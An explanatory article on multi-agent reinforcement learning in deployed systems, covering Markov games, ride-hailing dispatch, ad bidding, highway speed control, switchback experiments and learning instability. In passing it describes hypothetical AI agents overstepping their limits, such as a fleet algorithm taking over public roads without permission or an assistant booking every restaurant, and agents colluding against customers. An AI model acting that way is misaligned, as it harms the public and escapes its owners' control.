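# Multi-agent reinforcement learning in society: what changes when many learning agents act on a population

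## Learning agents, shared environments and the people in them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that studies several programs learning by trial and error in a shared environment. Much of the research concerns games, robots and simulated traffic, but these programs, or similar ones, can also set prices, route cars, match riders with drivers, choose the next video and trade for their owners. The shared environment then includes the public and other people's programs. A program that behaved well when its maker tested it alone may behave differently there, and the people around it may change too.

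### From one learner to several

In its basic form, reinforcement learning involves a single agent, a program that chooses actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, explains the parts with an imaginary video app. The agent's action is to pick the next clip whenever one ends or the user swipes it away. Its observation is the information it has about the user, mainly which clips they watched and which they skipped. The state is a summary of the situation so complete that knowing more of the past would not improve a forecast of what comes next. It includes the user's mood, which the observation rarely does. The reward might be minutes watched. The policy, usually written $\pi$, is the rule the agent uses to choose an action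 based on what it observes. The designer chooses the reward but doesn't have to write the policy by hand, because the agent learns it by trying clips, recording the minutes watched and shifting towards choices that led to more viewing.

What the agent maximises is a sum of rewards over time, normally with later rewards counting for less. This sum is the discounted return:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

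The discount factor, $\gamma$, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose one clip holds the user for five minutes before he closes the app, and another holds him for three minutes and leads to a second three-minute clip. The first option is worth 5 and the second is worth $3 + 3\gamma$, which is 5.7 if $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 4.5 if $\gamma$ is 0.5. With the same data, the agent chooses the second option at 0.9 and the first at 0.5, so whoever set $\gamma$ has helped to decide what sort of viewing the app encourages. Gilbert and colleagues describe the same problem in driving. A car that plans over too short a horizon may learn to brake hard just before a stop sign, while one that plans over too long a horizon may drive very slowly to save fuel for junctions miles ahead.

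Now put two agents in one building. Two flats draw heat from a small shared boiler, and each has a learning thermostat that can draw at a normal rate or an extra rate. How warm either flat gets depends on what both thermostats do, and so does the temperature of the water left for the next hour. The standard model of such a situation is a Markov game, also called a stochastic game. It consists of:

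- agents $1, \dots, n$ (the two thermostats);
- a set of states $S$ (both room temperatures and the boiler's);
- for each agent $i$, a set of actions $A_i$ (normal or extra);
- a transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$, which gives the probability of the next state $s'$ from the present state and everyone's actions;
- for each agent, a reward function $R_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$ (comfort minus the bill);
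- a discount factor $\gamma$.

Agent $i$ tries to make its own expected return as large as possible:

$$V_i(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_i(s_t, a_{1,t}, \dots, a_{n,t})\right]$$

The difficulty is that agent $i$ controls only $\pi_i$, but its return depends on every policy in the brackets on the left. With $n = 1$, the model reduces to the single-agent case, known as a Markov decision process. In practice, each agent also usually observes only part of the state. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature only in its own room.

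A table of rewards for a single hour shows what can go wrong. Each cell gives flat A's reward first, then flat B's.

| | Flat B draws normal | Flat B draws extra |
|---|---|---|
| **Flat A draws normal** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Flat A draws extra** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gains a point by drawing extra (4 against 3, or 2 against 1), and the same holds for B. Both drawing extra is therefore the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no single agent can gain by changing only its own. It yields 4 points in all. If both draw at the normal rate they get 6, and that is the social optimum: the outcome with the best total result for everyone affected. "Everyone affected" takes in more than the agents. If fumes from the boiler drift into a third flat, that tenant's loss belongs in the total although the tenant has no thermostat in the game. (Adding up different people's comfort is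 a moral choice as well as a piece of arithmetic.)

Other games have several equilibria, such as everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right. In the full Markov game, unlike its one-hour slice, a policy can also depend on how cold the water is now, and therefore on how greedy the neighbour was earlier.

How the thermostats learn affects the outcome a good deal. Independent learners each learn from their own experience and treat the others as part of the environment. Thermostat A learns that extra heat pays slightly better, whatever else is happening, and gradually comes to choose it. Thermostat B does the same, and both flats settle at 2. Neither thermostat can find out why, because a neighbour taking extra heat and a weak boiler look the same from inside one flat. Each thermostat's environment also keeps changing, because the other's policy changes as it learns.

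In joint training, one owner trains the agents together, using information about all of them. A landlord could reward both thermostats with the combined comfort of the two flats. Drawing extra while the neighbour draws normal now lowers the score from 6 to 5, so a thermostat no longer gains by doing so. After training, each thermostat can run on its own readings. Joint training does not guarantee the optimum, though. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point to the credit assignment problem: when several agents learn at once in a complicated setting, it can be unclear whose action caused a good or bad result.

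### Four ways a deployed agent can change

"Learning agent" is a loose label for products already in public use, and it matters which kind of change a claim is about.

Some agents keep learning while they work, such as a thermostat that adjusts its parameters after every cold morning. The whole theory of learning in Markov games applies to these agents, including the questions of whether they converge, to what, and how fast. They are also the agents for which responsibility is hardest to assign. Gilbert and colleagues ask who is responsible when a user starts watching violent extremist videos and the system learns to show nothing else.

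Other systems do not learn between updates, but engineers periodically retrain them on fresh logs. Those logs come from people who have been living with the previous version, so they can reflect performativity, the effect by which a deployed model changes the population it was trained on. Gilbert and colleagues observe that ordinary predictive models show much the same feedback as reinforcement learning once a firm retrains them this way, and they call the practice "human-driven RL". If several firms retrain in turn, each on data that the others' models have helped to shape, learning dynamics from game theory become relevant to them too, on the timescale of their releases.

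A frozen policy does not learn, so results about whether learners converge do not apply to it. Its effects can still change, because tenants, competitors and other programs adjust to it. The useful tools for studying these changes are equilibrium analysis, which tests whether the policy is still a good response to what everyone else now does, and evidence about how people react.

Language-model agents fit none of these descriptions neatly. Such an agent is built on a large language model, usually trained in part by reinforcement learning, and acts through tools and text. Its parameters may be fixed, but its behaviour changes during a task as its context grows. The context is the text it works from, including instructions, replies from a counterpart and results of earlier steps. For example, an agent with two refusals in its context may bid higher the third time. This adaptation is lost when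 the context is cleared, unless the surrounding software has saved notes. Equilibrium analysis applies to these agents, as does work on conventions and on correlated choices, the tendency of agents with the same model, data or instructions to act alike in the same situation. Theorems about step-by-step parameter updates do not apply without further argument.

A simulation in which agents learn from each other over a million rounds is direct evidence about products that keep learning while people use them, or about training before release. It is at best suggestive about products that stop learning once they are released.

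### Control, behavioural and exogenous feedback

Gilbert and colleagues divide the subject another way, by the feedback loops between an agent and the world. The simplest is control feedback, in which the agent's actions change constantly in response to observations while the rule for choosing them stays the same. An old-fashioned thermostat, for example, reads the temperature, switches the furnace on or off, and reads again. Cruise control works this way, and so does a doctor following a fixed schedule for adjusting a dose.

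Behavioural feedback changes the rule, or policy, that an agent uses to choose its actions. The agent compares how well its past actions worked and updates its policy, balancing exploring new actions against exploiting those that have worked. The thermostat would then learn which method of controlling the furnace keeps the room closest to the target, instead of only deciding when to switch it on. Reinforcement learning automates this revision, which an expert does in conventional engineering, so it can be used in areas like music recommendation, where no one has a physical model to work from.

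Exogenous feedback, or exo-feedback, occurs when an agent's surroundings drift in response to its deployed policy in ways that its formal model does not include. Finer control over heating may change what people regard as a comfortable home, or the electrical load of a building, a town or a region. A recommender that favours attention-grabbing videos may lead creators to make videos that spread outrage and conspiracy theories. Some of these changes eventually affect the agent's reward, for example when a room no longer behaves as it used to, but the designer's specification does not represent their cause.

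Gilbert and colleagues describe multi-agent training as a way to bring exo-feedback within the reach of behavioural feedback. If a designer models the neighbour's thermostat as another learner and trains the agent alongside it, the agent can learn to anticipate the neighbour's reaction, which would otherwise appear as unexplained drift. They link this to Goodhart's law, which they state as the idea that efforts to control a metric may backfire once others respond to it strategically. An agent that has met strategic responses in training should be better able to predict them in use. Single-agent methods can serve a similar purpose. Gilbert and colleagues mention research that lengthens a recommender's planning horizon so that it accounts for the satisfaction of the people who make the content.

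They explain the idea but are wary of it. Social cues that a designer might have handled deliberately now enter the policy automatically, and agents may react to one another before a human regulator can step in. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to each other briefly caused what they put at a trillion-dollar market loss. The crash is good evidence of how fast such reactions can be, but much weaker evidence about learning, since algorithms with fixed rules can also set each other off. They therefore ask a lot of designers, who must show that the multi-agent set-up does better than conventional methods, keep possible losses below the threshold of contagion, and specify the simulated environments closely enough for a regulator to check what the agents learned. Meeting these demands would require documentation, for which the white paper proposes a format called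 Reward Reports. In 2022 they thought existing theory was not enough to meet the demands.

Training is also limited to the reactions that the designer thought to simulate. A landlord can model the second thermostat with some confidence, but will find it harder to foresee that a dissatisfied tenant will buy an electric heater or how a rival's software will behave.

### How experts have framed the risk

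Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sort the failures of multi-agent systems by what the agents want and whether outsiders want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents share an objective but fail to align their behaviour. Conflict, defined broadly, is any outcome among agents with partly different objectives that could be improved for one of them without making another worse off. The two overheating flats count as a conflict even though nobody is hostile. Collusion is cooperation that outsiders do not want, as when firms keep prices high at their customers' expense. Collusion looks like success in a payoff table that lists only the sellers, so the social optimum has to take account of people outside the game.

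A small experiment illustrates miscoordination. One copy of the language model GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned on the American practice of pulling to the right for an ambulance and another on an Indian convention of pulling to the left, and the two were then put on the same simulated road. Unspecialised models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 runs, while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40. These figures are weak evidence of how often this would happen on a real road, because training two agents on clashing rules makes a clash likely and the model is several generations old. The experiment does show that two agents can each follow their own rule correctly and still block the ambulance. The example of conflict is hypothetical and involves a digital assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town and later cancels all but one.

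The paper also lists seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, difficulties of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or capabilities that appear only in the group) and multi-agent security. Hammond and colleagues do not present the list as complete, and its items overlap. They expect miscoordination to recede as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. But conflict and collusion arise from incentives, and more capable agents may act on those more effectively. Making every agent perfectly loyal to its owner would not help if the owners' interests diverge. Hammond and colleagues say AI systems could mediate disputes or monitor agreements, but they see no guarantee that delegating to machines will make people more cooperative.

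*Institutional AI* (2026) sets out the scheme as background to a study of collusion among language models in simulated markets. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) concludes from it that such hazards can be entirely absent when agents run alone, and that safety tests of single agents cannot predict them. "Cannot" is perhaps too strong, since a test that revealed an agent's incentives would give some warning, but a thermostat tested in an otherwise empty building would still pass a safety test.

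*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on how serious 24 categories of AI risk are. The survey ran between September and November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously over repeated rounds, see one another's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. One category was multi-agent risk, defined by incentives that can lead to conflict or collusion, and by structures that can create cascading failures, selection pressures, security vulnerabilities and a lack of shared information and trust. Experts rated severity only for categories in which they had relevant expertise, and 109 claimed expertise in multi-agent risk.

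The experts did not rate multi-agent risk among the five most severe categories if institutions carry on as they are, and it was not among the five that the whole panel most often named as a top concern. Assuming pragmatic mitigations, they gave every category at least a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2030, meaning, for instance, more than a million deaths or losses of more than 100 billion US dollars. They put five categories above 10%. Multi-agent risk was not one of them, so its figure lies between 5% and 10%.

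These percentages summarise beliefs. Saeri and colleagues warn that they are not calibrated frequencies, and that specialists tend to assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than practised forecasters do. The categories are also hard to separate. One panellist called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks", and a cyberattack by coordinated agents could just as well be classed under cyberattacks. Another feared that society would come to depend so heavily on millions of interacting agents that it could no longer switch them off to find a fault. Some of the disagreement about who should act is about values. Saeri and colleagues note that whether companies that supply computing infrastructure bear responsibility for multi-agent risk depends on how one weighs immediate against distant causes, which more data will not settle.

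### One owner or many

The options for fixing a bad equilibrium depend largely on who owns the agents. The landlord who owns both thermostats can pool their readings, train them jointly, reward total comfort and withdraw both if something goes wrong. If each tenant has bought a thermostat, nobody holds all the data, and a tenant who installs a considerate model while the neighbour keeps a greedy one drops from 2 points to 1. Hammond and colleagues likewise argue that remedies from cooperation research that require every agent to use the same learning algorithm, or that rewrite the agents' objectives, are unlikely to help when self-interested companies build the agents independently.

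One owner may run many agents because parts of a job have to happen in different places at once, because a single controller would be too complex to work, or so that the others can carry on when one fails. A delivery company's vans and a warehouse's robots are examples, and they typically fail by miscoordinating. Agents with separate owners do not always have conflicting aims. Two self-driving cars from rival firms, for example, would both lose far more from a collision than either could gain from risky overtaking.

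A fleet with a single owner can still be unsafe for everyone else, because the owner optimises the fleet's total reward while the fleet shares the road with pedestrians, other drivers and other fleets. Gilbert and colleagues ask under what conditions a self-driving car company's algorithm could take control of public roads, without explicit permission or agreement, in order to run its fleet well. Joint training would make such a fleet better at whatever its owner had chosen to reward.

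A building where every tenant buys the same thermostat from one manufacturer falls in between. The tenants' interests remain separate, but a single software update can change all their agents overnight.

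## Learning systems already in use and how their effects are measured

In the best-documented public deployments, one organisation owns all the agents. These agents match passengers with drivers, bid for advertising space and manage traffic. Researchers often call these systems multi-agent, but several run a single policy in many places at once or use a policy trained as if it were the only learner. Most of the evidence comes from the organisations that built the systems. The effects are also hard to measure because a policy that changes a shared market or road changes it for the comparison group too.

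### Ride-hailing dispatch

Every few seconds a ride-hailing company has to decide which driver collects which rider. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of how sending the nearest driver can lengthen the total pickup time. A rider calls, two minutes from driver B and three from driver A. A minute later a second rider calls, five minutes from B and ten from A. If B has already gone to the first rider, A has to collect the second and the two pickups take 12 minutes in all, whereas the opposite pairing would take 8. Lyft, the American company the paper describes, therefore groups requests and free drivers into batches, and a conventional optimiser picks the set of pairs with the highest total score.

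Reinforcement learning supplies the scores. For each place and time $s$, the system estimates $V(s)$, the money an average driver there will earn over the next few hours. The score of a trip is

$$\Delta = r + (1-p)\left(\gamma^{d} V(s') - V(s)\right)$$

where $r$ is the expected fare, $p$ the chance of a cancellation, $d$ the length of the trip and $s'$ the destination. Suppose a driver is downtown, where $V$ is 130 dollars, and ignore discounting and cancellations. A 20-dollar trip to a quiet suburb worth 100 scores $20 + 100 - 130 = -10$. A 15-dollar trip to an airport short of drivers, worth 140, scores 25, so the optimiser prefers the cheaper trip.

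Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders keeps learning while people use it. After each match, it moves $V(s)$, its estimate of a driver's future earnings from state $s$, a small step towards the fare plus the estimated value of the destination. When Miami ran short of drivers on New Year's Eve, the estimates rose above the previous week's, then came back down within days.

Azagirre and colleagues treat each driver as an agent, but all the drivers share one model and one set of values, and the central optimiser makes the matches. The software therefore contains only one learner. This is a Markov game with $n = 1$, a decision process for one typical driver that the company applies to everyone, although the human drivers also adapt to the software.

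Lyft introduced the method in all its markets in late 2021. Its matching system handles hundreds of millions of matches a year. In the trials before the launch, the share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3% and the share of five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft used internal models to estimate the extra revenue at more than 30 million dollars a year. All but one of the paper's authors list Lyft as their present or former employer.

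DiDi, a Chinese company that operates in several countries, built something similar. Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, describe a dispatcher that matches drivers every two seconds and updates one shared table of location values every ten. As the day goes on and the estimates improve, the score gives less weight to the fare and more to the destination. DiDi tested a limited version for two weeks in five cities, alternating it with the existing method. The changes relative to that method were:

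| City | Ride requests | Driver income | Completed share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4.5 million | +1.98% | +0.26% |
| II | 6.1 million | +1.26% | +0.68% |
| IV | 1.0 million | +0.28% | +0.45% |
| V | 0.5 million | −0.74% | −0.82% |
| VI | 0.2 million | +0.15% | −1.10% |

Driver income, weighted by requests, rose by 1.34%, and nearly all of the increase came from the two largest cities. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suspect that short-sighted matching already does well where riders and drivers are sparse. In late December 2021, DiDi made the algorithm the main dispatcher in one large city outside China, where it handled hundreds of thousands of requests a day.

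*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the reliable gains at only around one per cent, since the old matcher was already strong. Earlier DiDi systems used a neural network that engineers had trained on stored data. Azagirre and colleagues note that such a network might go a week or so without an update, which makes it an example of what Gilbert and colleagues called "human-driven RL". In *An End-to-End Reinforcement Learning Based Approach for Micro-View Order-Dispatching*, Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024) propose that one learned policy also do the optimiser's job. Their evidence comes from benchmarks built on DiDi's data, which is weaker than evidence from a live launch.

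### Automated bidding for advertisements

Software can auction advertising space on a web page while the page loads. An advertiser sets a goal, such as maximizing sales within a budget, and an automated bidder adjusts the bids through the day. The platform often runs both the auction and the bidding software, even though the software pursues the goals of advertisers who compete with one another.

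Researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, have treated ad bidding as a multi-agent problem for years. Jin, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Real-Time Bidding with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising*, sorted advertisers into clusters and gave each cluster one agent. Coordinated agents did better on the overall objectives than agents that each served only their own cluster. *A Cooperative-Competitive Multi-Agent Framework for Auto-bidding in Online Advertising* (2021) handles millions of advertisers by merging those with the same objective into one average agent. The number of learners then depends on the number of objectives, so a million advertisers may share a handful of policies. In tests on Alibaba's platform, this method produced higher revenue and social welfare than the baseline methods. In auction research, social welfare normally means the total value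 to the bidders, so it leaves out the people who see the advertisements.

Other bidders use single-agent methods. *Sustainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding* (2022) aims to maximise the value one advertiser gets and treats all the others as part of the environment. In a live test, its method beat a multi-agent method on the measures that matter to a single advertiser. The paper describes the comparison as not quite proper, because the multi-agent method also looks after the platform and the other advertisers. A bidder that wins more for its own client may leave the market as a whole better off, worse off or unchanged.

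*PlatformBid* (2026), a benchmark for learned bidders, reports that the mainstream approach is to train them on logs of past auctions, which is safer than letting them experiment with clients' money. Such a bidder's policy stays fixed between updates, although its rivals may change in the meantime. The benchmark puts many bidders in one simulated market and sets a floor price so that they cannot collude on low bids at the platform's expense. Sellers' pricing software raises the opposite concern, collusion on high prices.

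### Two systems on one highway

The best-known road experiment took place on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, in November 2022. CIRCLES, a consortium of universities and carmakers, wanted to find out whether a few specially controlled cars could largely remove stop-and-go waves from real traffic. These waves can form on a crowded road without an accident or narrow lane, because a small change of speed can grow as each driver reacts to the car in front. In an earlier experiment on a circular track, one controlled car among about 20 human drivers had largely removed the waves.

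*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-layer design. A central server combined traffic data with reports from the test cars and sent each car a target speed. A controller in each car then adjusted the cruise control. In the 97 Nissan Rogues among the 100 cars, the controller did this by imitating presses of the steering-wheel buttons. A human driver steered each car.

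Some controllers were mathematical formulas and others were learned. The learned one observed the car's speed, the target speed, the cruise-control settings and whether a vehicle was ahead. Its reward favoured accelerating gently, staying close to the target speed and keeping average fuel use low, and penalised gaps that were too short or too long. The team trained it in a single-lane simulator, where one automated car followed a replay of a real driver, with simulated human drivers behind. Because there was only one learner, *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (2024), which covers the learned controllers, describes the work as scaling up "single-agent RL algorithms". The cars did not learn on the road, but the modular design let the team use data less than a day old to choose a controller for the next run. The controllers set only speed and following distance, so the test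 does not show what happens when automated cars choose their own routes.

*Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that the CIRCLES fleet of 100 cars drove in the morning rush hour for five days, with more than 150 trained drivers. In *Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test for the CIRCLES consortium*, Ameli, McQuade and colleagues (2024) calculated that if all the cars drove the same 34-minute loop, they would add about 176 left turns an hour at a traffic light that normally handled 355. The resulting queue might have disrupted the traffic that the cars were meant to smooth, so the organisers planned two routes and split the fleet between them.

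Sources differ on the fleet's share of traffic. The project's final report, *CIRCLES*, puts the local share at "upwards of 2%", while Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* page gives about 5%. Both could be right for different stretches and hours, since Ameli and colleagues' estimates varied along the road.

The test was large, but its measured effect is less clear. Vanderbilt University says that the cars smoothed traffic waves and cut fuel use for everyone, but gives no figure for either. Ameli and colleagues mention "preliminary analyses" that suggest a measurable effect. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports smaller swings in speed around a single test car in one of the four lanes, measured with roadside cameras that tracked every vehicle. That car followed an explicit formula, so the result supports the idea that one well-driven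 car can calm the traffic around it, but doesn't show that a learned policy did so.

A newer system on the same highway better fits the term multi-agent. Since March 2024 a learned policy has set the variable speed limits on 67 overhead signs along 17 miles of the road. Nearly 160,000 commuters pass under the signs each day. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent … Speed Limit Control System*, call it the first field deployment of its kind. Each sign is an agent that observes the speed and density of traffic at its own sensor and at the next sensor upstream, as well as the limit just set at the next sign downstream. The team trained eight agents jointly in a simulator and then copied the policy to all 67 signs. The state transport department runs the system, and the policy doesn't learn in use.

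Fixed rules can override the policy, for example when it would post a limit far from the actual speed of traffic. Zhang and colleagues report that up to 98% of the policy's decisions are not overridden, excluding signs where the legal maximum is below 70 miles an hour. With those signs included, the share is 81% westbound and 87% eastbound. Even without them, it falls to about 87% in the eastbound rush hour, when the limits matter most. Drivers got a correct warning of slow traffic ahead 88.6% of the time, 14% better than under the earlier rule-based system.

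### Why ordinary A/B tests mislead

Technology companies usually evaluate a change with an A/B test. They randomly give half their users the new version, leave the other half with the old one and compare the two groups. This works well for a change like a new font, which affects only the user who sees it, but it can fail badly for dispatch, where the version one user gets can affect other users.

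In a hypothetical city with 100 ride requests, a company tests a new policy on half of its drivers. The policy sends them to wait where requests usually appear, so they get there first and win 60 rides, while the drivers on the old policy get 40. The test shows a 50% gain, since $60/40 = 1.5$, but the city still has only 100 rides. When the company gives every driver the new policy, each group gets 50 rides and the gain disappears.

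$Y(q)$ is the total number of rides when a share $q$ of drivers is on the new policy. The company wants to know $Y(1) - Y(0)$, which here is zero. The A/B test measures only how the two groups split the $Y(1/2)$ rides. Statisticians call this problem interference, meaning that one group's treatment changes the other group's results.

Interference can also hide a real improvement. Suppose the new policy spreads drivers so well that the city completes 110 rides, but both groups benefit equally and complete 55 each. The test shows no gain. Azagirre and colleagues ruled out an A/B test at Lyft because better-placed drivers would have helped riders in both groups.

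Advertising auctions are even more prone to interference between test groups, because one bidder's win is another's loss. If two groups of advertisers enter the same auctions in a live test, some of the better bidder's lead may come from winning auctions that the comparison group would otherwise have won. In tests of recommender systems, creators who adapt their videos to the new version change them for users in both groups.

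### Switching a whole city back and forth

The usual remedy is a switchback test, in which a whole city alternates between the policies. Everyone is on the same policy at any one time, so drivers on the new policy never compete with drivers on the old. In *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020) describe it as one of the most common experimental designs in the technology industry.

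Azagirre and colleagues illustrate the scheme with one-hour windows. In each region, the company randomly chooses which policy runs in the first hour and runs the other in the second. It repeats this for each pair of hours through the week, then reverses every assignment the following week. Over the two weeks, each policy therefore runs once in every hourly slot, such as eight o'clock on Monday morning, so neither benefits from having all the busy hours.

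The main bias that remains is carryover. When the policy changes, the drivers are still where the previous policy left them. Suppose the old policy produces 100 rides an hour once the city has settled and the new one produces 110, but the effect of a switch takes until the third hour to arrive in full:

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New policy, after the old** | 100 | 105 | 110 | 105 |
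| **Old policy, after the new** | 110 | 105 | 100 | 105 |

An analyst who averages whole windows finds no difference between the policies. If she discards the first two hours after each switch (the burn-in period), she gets the correct figures, 110 and 100, but loses two thirds of the data.

Lyft saw a similar delay. Most of its measures took two to three hours to settle, because the dispatcher can move a driver across town only by finding a passenger going that way. Lyft needed windows of more than four hours to measure the settled effect, which meant fewer windows per week and a longer trial. DiDi switched every three hours. If its cities adjusted as slowly as Lyft's, they were still adjusting for much of each window, and the estimated 1.34% gain in driver income may well be too low.

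*Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) models a single city observed for a time $T$ and finds that the error of a standard switchback test can't shrink faster than $1/\sqrt[3]{T}$. Halving the error then takes a trial at least eight times as long, compared with four times under the usual square-root rule. With burn-in periods, the error can shrink considerably faster. Another option is to switch treatments once a day, a design that *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) compares with faster switching. According to that paper, standard significance tests often fail to detect carryover.

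Besides carryover, *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) lists daily and weekly rhythms, outcomes that are correlated over time, and simultaneous experiments as sources of error. For instance, a coupon campaign that coincides with a new dispatch policy can make the policy look better than it is. Agents that update their estimates in use, as Lyft's and DiDi's do, add another difficulty. During the experiment, such an agent has to learn about a market that the old policy disturbs every few hours, and it may behave differently once it runs without a break.

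Test windows of a few hours are also too short to show slow reactions. Over months, higher earnings may attract more drivers until each driver earns no more than before, or a rival company may change its own dispatcher. Lyft's estimate of yearly revenue depends on the short-run effect lasting.

### Comparing regions, and before with after

A test by region leaves time for those reactions, because the company gives some cities the new policy for weeks or months and compares them with cities that keep the old one. But interference returns at the borders. If two neighbouring districts have 100 rides each and the new policy in the eastern one draws drivers across the boundary, the east might rise to 106 rides while the west drops to 94. The comparison would then show a gap of 12 rides, although the total is still 200. Using larger and more distant regions reduces this leakage, but there are fewer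 of them, and a festival or a transport strike in one can hide the effect of the policy.

Among the dispatch reports, DiDi's full launch in one city comes closest to such a test. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues compared that city with several control units before and after the change and found a 5.35% improvement in what they call "a major performance metric". This is about four times the income gain in the five-city trial. Part of the difference could be a real long-run benefit that the trial's three-hour windows missed. But the comparison has only one treated city, and the launch fell in late December, when holidays disrupt demand.

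The weakest design compares a place with its own past. Zhang and colleagues report that crashes on the controlled part of Interstate 24 fell by 26% from one year to the next, and secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier one, by 50%. They call the data preliminary. Weather, traffic volumes or policing could also have changed between the years. The baseline is the road without variable speed limits, so even if the speed limits caused the whole fall, the comparison wouldn't show that the learned policy prevents more crashes than the rule-based system it replaced.

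## Why other learners make the environment unstable

A switchback test works if a city settles within a few hours of a policy change. When several agents in the city keep learning, the city may never settle, because each agent's behaviour is part of what the others are trying to learn.

### A moving target

In a Markov game, the transition rule $P$ depends on everyone's actions. An independent learner records only its own action and what came next, so the probabilities it faces are averages over whatever the others are doing at the time. Let $a_{-i}$ stand for the actions of every agent except $i$, and $\pi_j^t$ for agent $j$'s policy at time $t$. Agent $i$ then faces

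$$P_i^t(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j^t(a_j \mid s)$$

$$R_i^t(s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} R_i(s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j^t(a_j \mid s)$$

The averages on the left can change whenever another agent updates its policy, even though the rules of the game, $P$ and $R_i$, never do. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, calls the change in the first average "kernel drift". The more common names are non-stationarity and the moving-target problem.

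Suppose that after flat A draws extra heat from the boiler it shares with flat B, the water runs cold with probability 0.1 if B drew normally and 0.5 if B also drew extra. While B draws extra 20% of the time, A gets cold water after 18% of its extra draws. Once B has learned to draw extra 90% of the time, this rises to 46%, even though the boiler has not changed. A's expected reward for drawing extra falls from 3.6 to 2.2.

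The usual proofs that a single agent learns the best policy assume that transition probabilities and expected rewards stay fixed. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it moves the estimate a little towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. In a fixed environment, these corrections leave only one set of estimates unchanged on average. The agent's estimates converge to that set if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and shrinks its corrections at a suitable rate. When the other agents learn too, their changing behaviour alters the transition probabilities and expected rewards the agent faces, so the set of estimates it is converging towards also changes.

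Shrinking the corrections then makes learning too slow. Suppose A's estimate for drawing extra is a plain average of the rewards it has received from doing so. B draws normally on the first 1,000 of these occasions and draws extra on the next 100. A's estimate is then 3.82, although drawing extra now yields 2. Giving recent rewards more weight would help, but it would also make the estimate more sensitive to chance fluctuations.

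If the other agents' policies are frozen, the averages over their actions become constant and the single-agent proofs apply again, so a test against frozen partners can miss the instability.

### Matching pennies, step by step

A two-player game illustrates what can happen when both sides learn. Each player shows a coin, either heads or tails. Player one wins a point from player two if the coins match and loses one if they differ. If player one shows heads with probability $x$ and player two with probability $y$, player one's expected payoff is $(2x-1)(2y-1)$ and player two's is the negative of that. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time.

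Write $a = x - \tfrac12$ and $b = y - \tfrac12$ for the players' distances from the equilibrium. Player one's payoff is then $4ab$. Its slope with respect to $a$, which tells player one how to improve, is $4b$. The slope of player two's payoff with respect to $b$ is $-4a$. Gradient learning means taking a small step, of size $h$, in the direction of improvement:

$$a' = a + 4hb, \qquad b' = b - 4ha$$

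Squaring and adding the two, the terms in $ab$ cancel:

$$a'^2 + b'^2 = (1 + 16h^2)(a^2 + b^2)$$

So each step takes the pair further from the equilibrium, wherever they start. With $h = 0.05$, the squared distance grows by 4% a step, so the distance grows by about 2%. The distance goes from 0.1 to 0.5 in about 82 steps, because $1.0198^{82} \approx 5$.

Suppose player one starts at 60% heads and player two at 50%. Tails wins more often for player two, so it shifts towards tails. Player one then does better with tails as well, and after eight steps it is down to about 50% heads, but by now player two shows heads only 38% of the time. Player one keeps moving towards tails, and player two turns back towards heads. A full cycle takes about 32 steps, and the cycles widen until a probability reaches its limit of 0 or 1.

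Each player changes its strategy in a way that would improve its payoff if the other player's strategy stayed fixed. The players spiral away from the equilibrium because their steps have a finite size. If the steps were infinitely small, the players would circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. Smaller steps therefore slow the outward drift but don't bring the players to the equilibrium.

Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, found the same outward spiral when two simulated gradient learners played rock-paper-scissors, and gave the same explanation. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, also observed persistent cycles in a laboratory population of people who played the game repeatedly with random partners.

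### From cycles to chaos

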